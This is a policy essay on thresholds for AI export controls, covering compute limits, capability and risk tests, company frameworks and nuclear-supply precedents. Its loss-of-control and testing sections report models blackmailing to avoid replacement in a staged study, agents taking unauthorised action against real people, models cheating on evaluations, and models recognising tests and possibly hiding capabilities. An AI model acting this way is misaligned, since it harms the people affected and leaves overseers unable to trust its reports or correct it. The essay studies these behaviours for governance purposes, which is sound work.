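The training time can be calculated without knowing which chip is used. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 12 million ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion operations per second (7.5 × 10^17). At an assumed utilisation of 40%, which would vary between training runs, the customer gets 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 33 million seconds, or 386 days, and 10^26 take 10.6 years. If the developer can do the whole run with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, these times halve to 193 days and 5.3 years.

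With the methods assumed here, a company that stays just below the threshold cannot train a model at the Diffusion Rule's line of 10^26 operations within any useful period. To finish in 100 days, it would need about 39 times the capacity, or about 29,000 H100s. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception was more than twice as large. An earlier US order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required cloud companies to report only clusters above 10^20 operations per second, over 130 times the capacity that now requires a licence.

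One reason to set the threshold low is that BIS says it wants to prevent these companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes much less computing power. Another is that better training methods may reduce the computing power needed for training. However, a low threshold would require licences for more ordinary business, which is easier to defend under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial.

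### The European threshold, and how thresholds drift

The European Union uses a training-compute threshold to regulate models in its own market. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is ten times lower than the American one, which is easier to justify because crossing it does not trigger a licence requirement and the developer can try to show that its model does not belong in the category.

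Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the EU threshold for staying fixed while the industry advances. The criticism applies to any fixed threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Nobody knows how fast this will continue, so the table below uses two assumed rates, a threefold and a sixfold gain every year. It shows how many operations an ability that requires 10^26 today would require in three years. The last row uses the capacity of 12 million TPP from the calculation above, again with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

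| | Today | In three years, at 3x a year | In three years, at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 1 | 27 | 216 |
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Time needed on 12 million TPP | 10.6 years | 143 days | 18 days |

At either rate, the computing power needed for the abilities that the 10^26 threshold was meant to control would end up far below that threshold. It would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about two years at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, a customer just below the November threshold could do in under three weeks what now takes a decade. These figures assume that the gains apply equally to large and small training runs, which may be wrong, but even much slower progress would weaken a fixed threshold within a few years.

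The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold, and governments have had to do this before. In 2006 the United States replaced its measure of computer performance because it had not kept up with changes in computer design (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). Whether an AI threshold should go up or down depends on what it is meant to cover. Regulators who want to cover every model above a given level of danger have to lower it, while those who want to cover only the leading models have to raise it, because the training compute of those models has been growing. Ansari reports that it has doubled about every six months, which would mean a 64-fold increase in three years, and cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

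A rising threshold suits a government that wants to keep a lead but not one that wants to prevent catastrophe, because a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when others overtake it. In an agreement between rivals, the compute threshold would therefore have to fall over time and cover more developers. Negotiators could write an automatic reduction into the text, but they would have to agree on the rate. If one side assumed that efficiency improved threefold each year and the other assumed sixfold, their thresholds would differ by a factor of eight after three years.

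### The case for counting operations

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through computing power. Besides the physical advantages that chips have over data and algorithms, it notes that large training runs are hard to hide because they often need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Companies can also measure and report computing power. An export officer can determine whether a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is above 4,800 from a specification and perhaps a laboratory test, without having to judge what makes AI dangerous.

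A compute threshold can also be applied before training starts, because the developer already knows roughly how many operations it will use. A government that licenses chips acts even earlier, before the buyer can begin training. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model, and by then someone may have stolen or released the weights.

The small number of suppliers may matter most for an international agreement. Sastry and colleagues report that a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A handful of governments could therefore make a chip threshold effective, much as a supplier regime does. The threshold would stop being effective if excluded countries built their own supply chains, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of controlling compute.

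These advantages are stronger for chips than for training compute. A laboratory can test a chip, but governments usually have to rely on the developer's own figure for the size of a training run. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent way to check these figures, or to tell whether a developer has arranged its work to stay below a threshold. Cloud companies record the chip-hours they bill for, which would help verify training compute when a developer rents its chips from one provider, but would help less when a developer owns its data centres.

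### The objections

Many people object that the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a small model trained for one purpose can be dangerous even if it used little compute. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS itself warned that models trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons, and training such a model might use far fewer than 10^26 operations. The number of operations also doesn't measure safeguards, so a training threshold would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identically although their safeguards differed.

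Supporters reply that compute should only decide which models deserve a closer look, and that tests can then determine what to do about them. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, since their developers lose only the time that testing takes. But a dangerous model below the threshold would still go untested. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses of compute probably need other kinds of control. An agreement could add a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, for example, though it would then have to define such data.

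The reuse of existing models is harder to deal with. A developer can train a finished model further on a new subject with a small fraction of the original operations. If a rule counts only the new work, the result falls below the threshold even if it is more capable than the original. The natural fix is to add the operations behind the original model to the new ones. This works when the original developer has published its total or passes it on with the weights. But it also brings a very large number of minor variations above the threshold, so the rule would need an exception for changes that add little. If the original is an open-weight model that anyone can already download, a licence for the modified version protects only what the modification added.

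The remaining objection is that training compute leaves out the computing used when people run a model. Many recent models give better answers if they can work on a question for longer, so two models with the same training compute may differ widely in what they can do, depending on how much computing their users have. A user with enough chips can also run many copies at once.

A capacity threshold partly meets this objection, because chips count towards it whatever they are used for. But the November threshold leaves far more room for running models than for training them. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Utilisation tends to be lower when a model is answering questions, so suppose it is 10%. A customer with 12 million TPP could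 then produce about 375,000 tokens per second, enough for 7,500 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens per second.

To limit that kind of use, a government would have to set the threshold so low that it covered much ordinary commerce. BIS has already had to exempt capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and content. To apply that exemption, officials have to know what the chips are used for, which TPP does not measure.

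## Thresholds measured by capability and by risk

After a government uses a compute threshold to select AI models for closer review, it needs a measure more directly related to the harm it wants to prevent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses two such measures, capability and risk.

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

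A capability threshold is a test result that regulators or developers take as a sign that the risk has become unacceptable. One example would be a model breaking into a simulated company network without human help. The simulated break-in causes no harm itself, so the threshold is only as good as the reasoning that connects the test to real attacks.

### Using risk to choose the test

Koessler and colleagues want companies to explain how they get from an acceptable level of risk to a capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, including how many people would want to misuse it and how well their targets could defend themselves. Finally, it uses the risk model to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without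 added safeguards.

In 2024, companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and much less on how likely that was. A threshold chosen this way may be too strict, because attackers may be unable to get the model or society may have improved its defences. Thresholds may also be inconsistent. For example, cyber capabilities may trigger controls at a much lower level of risk than biological ones. Measuring both in a common unit, such as expected deaths or damage, would make this mismatch visible. Setting the risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

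Koessler and colleagues think estimates of each model's risk are still too unreliable to replace capability tests. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since developers know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers and weak targets. A company that wants approval can also choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. Asking different assessors about different stages of an attack would make this harder, because none of them would control the total. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform capability thresholds and final decisions, but not determine either.

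Negotiators of an international agreement would have even more reason to put the test in its text. Governments are unlikely to show rivals their intelligence on attackers or on their own weaknesses. To set a risk threshold, they would also have to agree on an acceptable level of risk, and regulators disagree about that even for familiar technologies. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people, which ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Two governments could still agree to license any model that passes a given test, even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

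### The added risk of one transfer

A developer that releases a model to the public has to think about everyone who might use it. A licensing officer has a narrower question, which is how much this transfer to this recipient would add to the danger that already exists. Koessler and colleagues call such an increase marginal risk. They advise stating it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in a common cause of death is far worse than a 5% rise in a rare one. For a single kind of attack, it could be calculated roughly like this:

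Added risk per year = chance that attackers get the model through this recipient × increase in the yearly chance of a successful attack if they do × damage from the attack

The first term depends on the recipient's honesty and security. The second depends on what the model can do, which safeguards survive the transfer, and what attackers could use instead of it.

In an example with invented numbers, an agreement limits the added risk of any transfer to $5 million a year in expected damage. The attack being considered would cause $10 billion in damage, and attackers have a 1% chance of carrying it out in a given year with their existing tools.

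| Transfer | Chance attackers get the model | Yearly chance of attack, without and with the model | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, ordinary security | 10% | 1% and 3% | $20 million |
| Weights, strong security | 1% | 1% and 3% | $2 million |
| Hosted access with safeguards | 20% | 1% and 1.1% | $2 million |
| Weights, ordinary security, after a similar open-weight model appears | 10% | 2.8% and 3% | $2 million |

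In the first case, the officer should refuse or negotiate. In the second, the recipient has accepted security measures as a condition of supply, which cuts the added risk by nine-tenths, although the model would get the same score on any test. In the third, attackers are more likely to get in, but the provider's filters and monitoring leave them with little they can use. A capability threshold would send all three cases to the officer.

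In the last case, the transfer adds little risk because attackers already have something nearly as good, so the officer approves it. But the expected damage without the transfer has risen from $100 million to $280 million a year. An officer who looks only at added risk will keep approving transfers even as the world gets more dangerous.

A supplier might even argue that a competitor will soon release something similar anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead each developer to act recklessly because it expects the others to. An agreement could at least limit the comparison to what attackers can already get.

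Small additions also accumulate. Ten transfers that each add $2 million add roughly $20 million in total, even though each is under the limit. US regulators replaced three separate risk limits for rocket launches with a single combined one to simplify licensing. An agreement could use a combined limit for a different purpose, to cap the total for each recipient or country over a year.

The comparison with existing tools can go out of date quickly, at least for cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model it had tested by June 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is much shorter than the four-year term of a typical US licence. AISI cautions, however, that the lag does not predict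 whether open models will match the larger jump that closed models made in April 2026.

The dispute over the June 2026 order was largely about added risk, since Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models already do most of what Fable 5 does, but says they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. If both points are right, cutting off Fable 5 added much less protection than cutting off Mythos 5.

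### Cyberattack

A cyber threshold might cover any model that can carry out a complete attack on a company's network without human help. AISI has built a test of almost exactly this, a simulated network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The AI starts with access to the network and has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine, analyse unfamiliar software and extract data from a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a tester can also score a partial attack.

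Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

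Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A threshold of success in half of all attempts would therefore need many more runs, or the same model would often score above it in one test and below it in another. A licence may also need to specify which version of a model it covers. Anthropic improved Mythos Preview without renaming it, so an exporter could test one version in good faith and ship a stronger one under the same name.

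The bigger limitation is that the simulated network has no security staff defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and makes no claim about well-defended ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a later outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

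This is probably the best evidence in any of the four domains, because the test resembles the harm and a computer can check whether the attack worked. A threshold based on attacking weakly defended networks would cover several models already in use, while one based on well-defended networks would first require a suitable test. AISI is still building a test with active monitoring and real-time response.

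### Biological and chemical weapons

A threshold might cover models that give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. AI models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work requires skills that a written answer may not convey. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to test whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work.

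Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is widely used in laboratories. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. They received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

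Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

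The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a threshold defined substantial help as making success twice as likely, this trial could not establish whether those models had crossed it.

Some features of the trial probably made AI look more useful to a would-be attacker than it is, and others less useful. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But people with more practice might have got more out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial did not cover chemical weapons.

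A licensing office could not run such a trial for every model. Two new models came out before the participants in this one finished, and the results appeared six months after it ended in August 2025. Trials like this would be more useful for checking whether cheaper tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

Specialised biological models need their own tests, and tests of whether their safeguards last. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. An officer who licensed the weights of such a model could not assume the safeguard would still be in place a year later.

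### AI research done by AI

An AI system that does AI research could help its owner build more dangerous systems faster. The threshold might be the point at which a model can do several weeks of a researcher's work unaided, or at which it doubles the pace of progress. Existing tests are narrower. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long a software task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. In a test by the research group Epoch, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and a recent model made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

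These tests mostly measure engineering. Researchers also have to choose worthwhile questions and interpret ambiguous results, and a test in which the finished program already exists does not measure those skills. The evidence therefore supports a threshold for long software tasks much better than one for faster AI progress.

Export controls also do little to limit this danger, because a developer that uses its own model to build the next one exports nothing. If a government refused to export such a model, rivals could reasonably suspect that it mainly wanted to keep its lead, since the refusal would deny them faster AI research. AI research is therefore a poor subject for a first agreement between rivals, however important it may be.

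### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. A threshold could cover models that can copy themselves to other computers, break out of a test environment or mislead the people testing them. AISI has built tests for the first two abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists self-replication and deliberate underperformance among the risks that OpenAI does not yet understand or measure well enough to treat like its main categories.

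A model might be able to escape but never try, so researchers also test what models tend to do by putting them in artificial situations. One Anthropic study gave models a reason to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a researcher on the study said his team had closed off other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach the goal, though the model could always have accepted being replaced. Critics doubt that such scenarios show how models behave in ordinary use. Defenders reply that the scenarios are stress tests and that the researchers said so clearly.

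Incidents now provide less artificial evidence. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cyber test in July 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the conditions were unusually permissive, but nobody had staged the behaviour. The incident shows that a model can act this way, but it gives a licensing officer almost no basis for estimating how often a model would do so when used by a particular buyer.

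Rival states share a strong interest in preventing loss of control of AI, even though the tests for it are weak. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, although the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the document is guidance, not law. As with AI research, loss of control could happen at home without any export. An export licence could still require recipients to contain a model at least as well as its developer does, which would help even if nobody could quantify the risk.

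### Why company levels do not transfer

Developers have written their own capability thresholds since 2023, and 16 of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set limits on severe risks. These thresholds are the obvious starting point for negotiators.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and as Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's levels CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons. Broadly, CB-1 concerns help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones.

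Both schemes distinguish the known from the new, but Anthropic's applies the distinction to the weapon and OpenAI's to the pathway. Suppose a model allowed one untrained person to make a known weapon that had previously taken a team of specialists. Anthropic's scheme points to CB-1 because the weapon is known. Under OpenAI's scheme, one could argue that the pathway is unprecedented and the model is therefore Critical. An agreement that equated High with CB-1 and Critical with CB-2 would place this model at two different levels.

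Each company writes its own definitions, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results, and can change its framework. OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its framework and reduced the number of levels to two. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but if an international agreement simply referred to the company's levels, the company could change the agreement's rules by revising its framework.

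The levels also have a different purpose. OpenAI has to add safeguards when a model reaches High, so it makes sense for the company to err on the side of caution. In late 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and within a month it classed the model as Critical.

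"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a developer deciding how carefully to guard a model. As an export trigger, it would require a licence whenever the tests were inconclusive. If licences came with a presumption of denial, developers would have a strong incentive to conclude that they could rule out the danger. High would also be a poor trigger, because it could soon cover every leading model and no longer distinguish between them. Negotiators could still borrow the descriptions of harm in these policies, provided they added their own tests and chose their own judges.

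### Problems with relying on tests

A model's score depends heavily on how much effort testers put in, including how many tokens they let it use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones, a long cyber task, with a limit below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could do reliably from about 2 hours to 14. If the threshold for requiring a licence were eight hours, these models would have needed one when tested at the higher limit but not at the lower.

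Negotiators could write the token limit, the tools and the number of attempts into an annex. Everyone would then measure the same thing, but the limit would need regular revision because newer models gain more from extra computing and tokens get cheaper. Alternatively, testers could keep raising the limit until the score stops improving, which is roughly what AISI is working towards. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 for one leading model, so ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. Cheating can also make scores too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, so someone has to check how the model got its result.

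A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent still worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. A model that can do this could in principle hide its capabilities. Varied tests from several organisations make hiding them harder but cannot rule it out. Success on a test is therefore much stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails to break into a network may have lacked the skill, had too few tokens or held back. An agreement should treat a low score as grounds for lighter review, but not as proof that the model is safe.

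Testing can't begin until a model is partly trained. This is a serious drawback for a rule meant to stop dangerous training, but a much smaller one for a rule on exporting models, because a government can require the test before the developer sends weights abroad or opens access to foreign users. The drawback remains for chip exports, because the model a buyer will train on the chips may be years away when a licensing officer approves the shipment. The officer therefore has to rely on computing power and what is known about the buyer.

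Finally, a precise public threshold might help the people it is meant to stop. A list of the laboratory steps at which AI makes the most difference would interest terrorists too. Because of this concern, Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing their trial. The board authorised publication, which suggests that researchers can release a good deal about methods and results without doing much harm, although one case is weak evidence.

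The usual compromise would be to publish what a test measures and which score triggers a licence, while keeping the tasks secret. Secrecy would also stop developers from training their models on the answers. But exporters could no longer check for themselves whether they need a licence, as a seller of chemical reactors can, and would have to ask an approved tester. Secrecy would be a bigger problem for rival governments, which would need to see each other's tests to trust the results. Sharing a good test of whether an AI can attack a well-defended network would reveal a fair amount about how to do it.

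## Nuclear supply rules as a precedent

Nuclear suppliers decided what to control by agreeing on a list of materials and machines that experts can identify, which required no secret tests. They also made inspections in the buyer's country a condition of sale. Proposals for governing AI often borrow from these rules, though critics doubt that the rules would work for a technology that is largely software.

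### From a treaty sentence to a trigger list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in March 1970. Article III.2 covers exports to states without nuclear weapons. A member may not provide them with uranium, thorium or plutonium, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the kinds of material that can fuel a bomb, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

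The treaty does not define that equipment, so a government that read the phrase strictly could lose sales to one that read it loosely. To prevent this, the fifteen supplier states of the Zangger Committee met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. According to documents reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they reached consensus in 1972, and their two memoranda are dated 14 August 1974.

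The members exchanged notes promising to apply the memoranda through their own export laws, and most sent identical letters to the IAEA, which published them. The memoranda became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The safeguards cover what the equipment produces as well as the equipment itself, so a country outside the NPT that buys a listed reactor must also put the plutonium made in it under safeguards. A chip agreement that followed this pattern would attach conditions to the models a buyer trained on the chips.

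An annex describes the listed equipment in detail, and the committee can change it by consensus without reopening the treaty. It did so eight times between 1978 and 2000, adding centrifuge equipment in 1984 and several other enrichment methods in 1994. In November 2025 it narrowed the controls on heavy water, which some reactors need, to cover only heavy water for use in a reactor. Negotiators of AI export controls could likewise put a stable phrase in the main text and the technical details in an annex.

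### The London guidelines

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven suppliers began meeting privately in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. More governments joined over the following years, including some that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

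The nuclear suppliers agreed on guidelines in 1977, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. In January 1978 fifteen governments sent them to the IAEA, along with a trigger list, criteria for technology transfers and levels of physical protection. The IAEA (1978) published them as information circular INFCIRC/254.

The fifteen countries that agreed on the nuclear supply rules included the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states. Rivals can evidently agree on such rules, but the two superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and the rules mainly restricted other countries. The United States and China would find it harder to agree on rules for AI, because each would want them to restrict the other.

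The 2016 edition of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), applies when a country without nuclear weapons wants to buy a power reactor. Before the sale, the buyer's government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive. The buyer's and supplier's governments must also agree on how well the buyer will protect the reactor and its fuel, and on who is responsible for them during transport.

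The buyer must already have an agreement in force with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities, an arrangement called full-scope safeguards. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply these safeguards, the supplier and the buyer should work out other checks. If the buyer rejects those checks, it should let the supplier take the equipment back. A similar return requirement could work for AI chips but not for model weights.

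If the buyer resells the reactor, the new recipient has to give the same assurances. This also applies to listed items that the buyer produces using supplied technology, so the buyer cannot avoid the conditions by copying what it bought. For the most sensitive items, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent. A similar clause in an AI agreement could cover new models that a recipient builds from licensed weights.

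Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition. The group added this principle in 1994 because membership of the NPT does not guarantee that a state will comply with it. The guidelines combine a technical list with a judgement about risk. A supplier can use that judgement to make the rules stricter, but not to waive safeguards for a buyer it trusts.

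The guidelines are stricter still about enrichment, which concentrates the useful form of uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for bombs. Suppliers rewrote the paragraphs on these technologies in 2011, and a letter reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) contains the new text. Under the current criteria, the buyer must, among other things, belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, have effective export controls, and meet agreed standards of security and safety.

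Under nuclear supply rules, a supplier of enrichment equipment should, as far as practicable, avoid transferring the technology for designing and making it. The buyer should get a working plant under conditions that do not let it build another. Hosted access to an AI model is similar, since customers can use the model without receiving its weights. Suppliers should also check that the buyer's security is at least as good as their own, a condition that would suit transfers of model weights.

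### Why the rules needed a second list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines stayed in force after 1978, but the group was inactive until 1991. The Zangger Committee kept updating its list during those years, so the technical work did not depend on regular political meetings. Neither body noticed in time that controlling only specially designed equipment left a large gap.

Iraq was running a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the NPT. According to the suppliers' account, which does not name the country, Iraq bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment on the trigger list. These items have ordinary industrial uses, so they did not count as "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work.

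In Warsaw in 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a separate dual-use list with its own guidelines and a no-undercut rule. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for trigger-list items. Before that, a country could buy a safeguarded reactor while running other nuclear facilities that nobody inspected. The new condition did not apply to contracts made by 3 April 1992. In 2004 the group added a catch-all control for unlisted items.

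AI negotiators could repeat the mistake of early nuclear supply rules, which covered only specialised items, if they listed only the most advanced chips and models. A buyer might combine many weaker chips or retrain a model that falls below the threshold. Nuclear suppliers responded by adding lighter controls on less specialised items. These dual-use items remain available for civilian industry and safeguarded nuclear work, whereas trigger-list items require full-scope safeguards.

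The group has also been slow to revise its lists. It began a fundamental review in 2010 and finished in 2013 with 54 amendments. It now updates the lists every year, but even that may be too slow for a capability threshold, because AI abilities can change a lot within months.

### What the nuclear numbers measure

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises this share. Weapons generally use uranium enriched above 90%, according to *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a commentary for the British institute Chatham House. The supply guidelines set a much lower limit of 20%. Before supplying an enrichment plant, a supplier should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above this limit, and should design the plant to make doing so as difficult as possible.

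The 20% line does not mark a sudden jump in difficulty. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

Work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. About 174 of those units, or nine-tenths, are needed to reach 20% enrichment. A country with a stock of 20% enriched uranium has therefore already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade, which is a good reason to set the control threshold well below that level.

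The IAEA also uses "significant quantities", each of which is roughly the amount of a nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. The amount differs between plutonium and uranium, and for uranium it depends on the enrichment. Inspectors plan their checks so that they are likely to notice if that much material goes missing. The significant quantity does not determine whether an export needs a licence. Centrifuge equipment, for example, is on the trigger list even though it contains no uranium when sold.

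These numbers are workable because they describe physical properties. Laboratories in rival countries should get the same enrichment level when they measure the same sample. Nuclear materials also leave distinctive traces, which Afina and Lewis say inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. Unlike compute thresholds, the numbers are fairly stable, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall several-fold every few years.

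Counts of chips and training operations are also physical measurements, but they indicate much less about danger than the size of a highly enriched uranium stockpile does.

### Did the principles bind? The case of India

The 1992 rule should have barred most nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. The guidelines allow an exception only when a transfer is essential for the safe operation of existing facilities and those facilities are under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) keep this exception.

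In July 2005 the United States and India issued a joint statement that raised the possibility of civilian nuclear trade, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to discuss the idea. In September 2008 the group agreed to allow exports to India for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities. India had undertaken to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept wider inspections, strengthen its export controls, follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members report approved transfers to the group.

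The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines had some effect. They were not legally binding, yet suppliers took three years to agree on an exemption for India instead of ignoring them. The United States and India signed their cooperation agreement in October 2008, a month after the exemption. Because the group decides by consensus, any member could have blocked the exemption, which probably gave members some leverage over its terms.

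But the exemption also shows how much a powerful member can weaken a principle. The group exempted India by name, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation. It published no criteria by which other countries could qualify, so a rival that made the same promises would have had no claim to the same treatment. Pakistan has long complained about this.

The exemption still requires transfers to meet all the other provisions of the guidelines as revised, and the current criteria for enrichment and reprocessing technology require NPT membership. On a plain reading, India still cannot get that technology. The case suggests that supplier principles can delay a sale and attach conditions to it, but are unlikely to stop one that a major supplier wants badly enough. An AI agreement could reduce the damage from exceptions by stating in advance what any country must do to earn one.

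### The buyers' complaint

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Many developing countries say the suppliers violate this bargain. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that critics call the suppliers' group a "cartel". The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing states, wants all countries to negotiate the controls together. Brazil and Egypt also object when suppliers require an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than the treaty demands.

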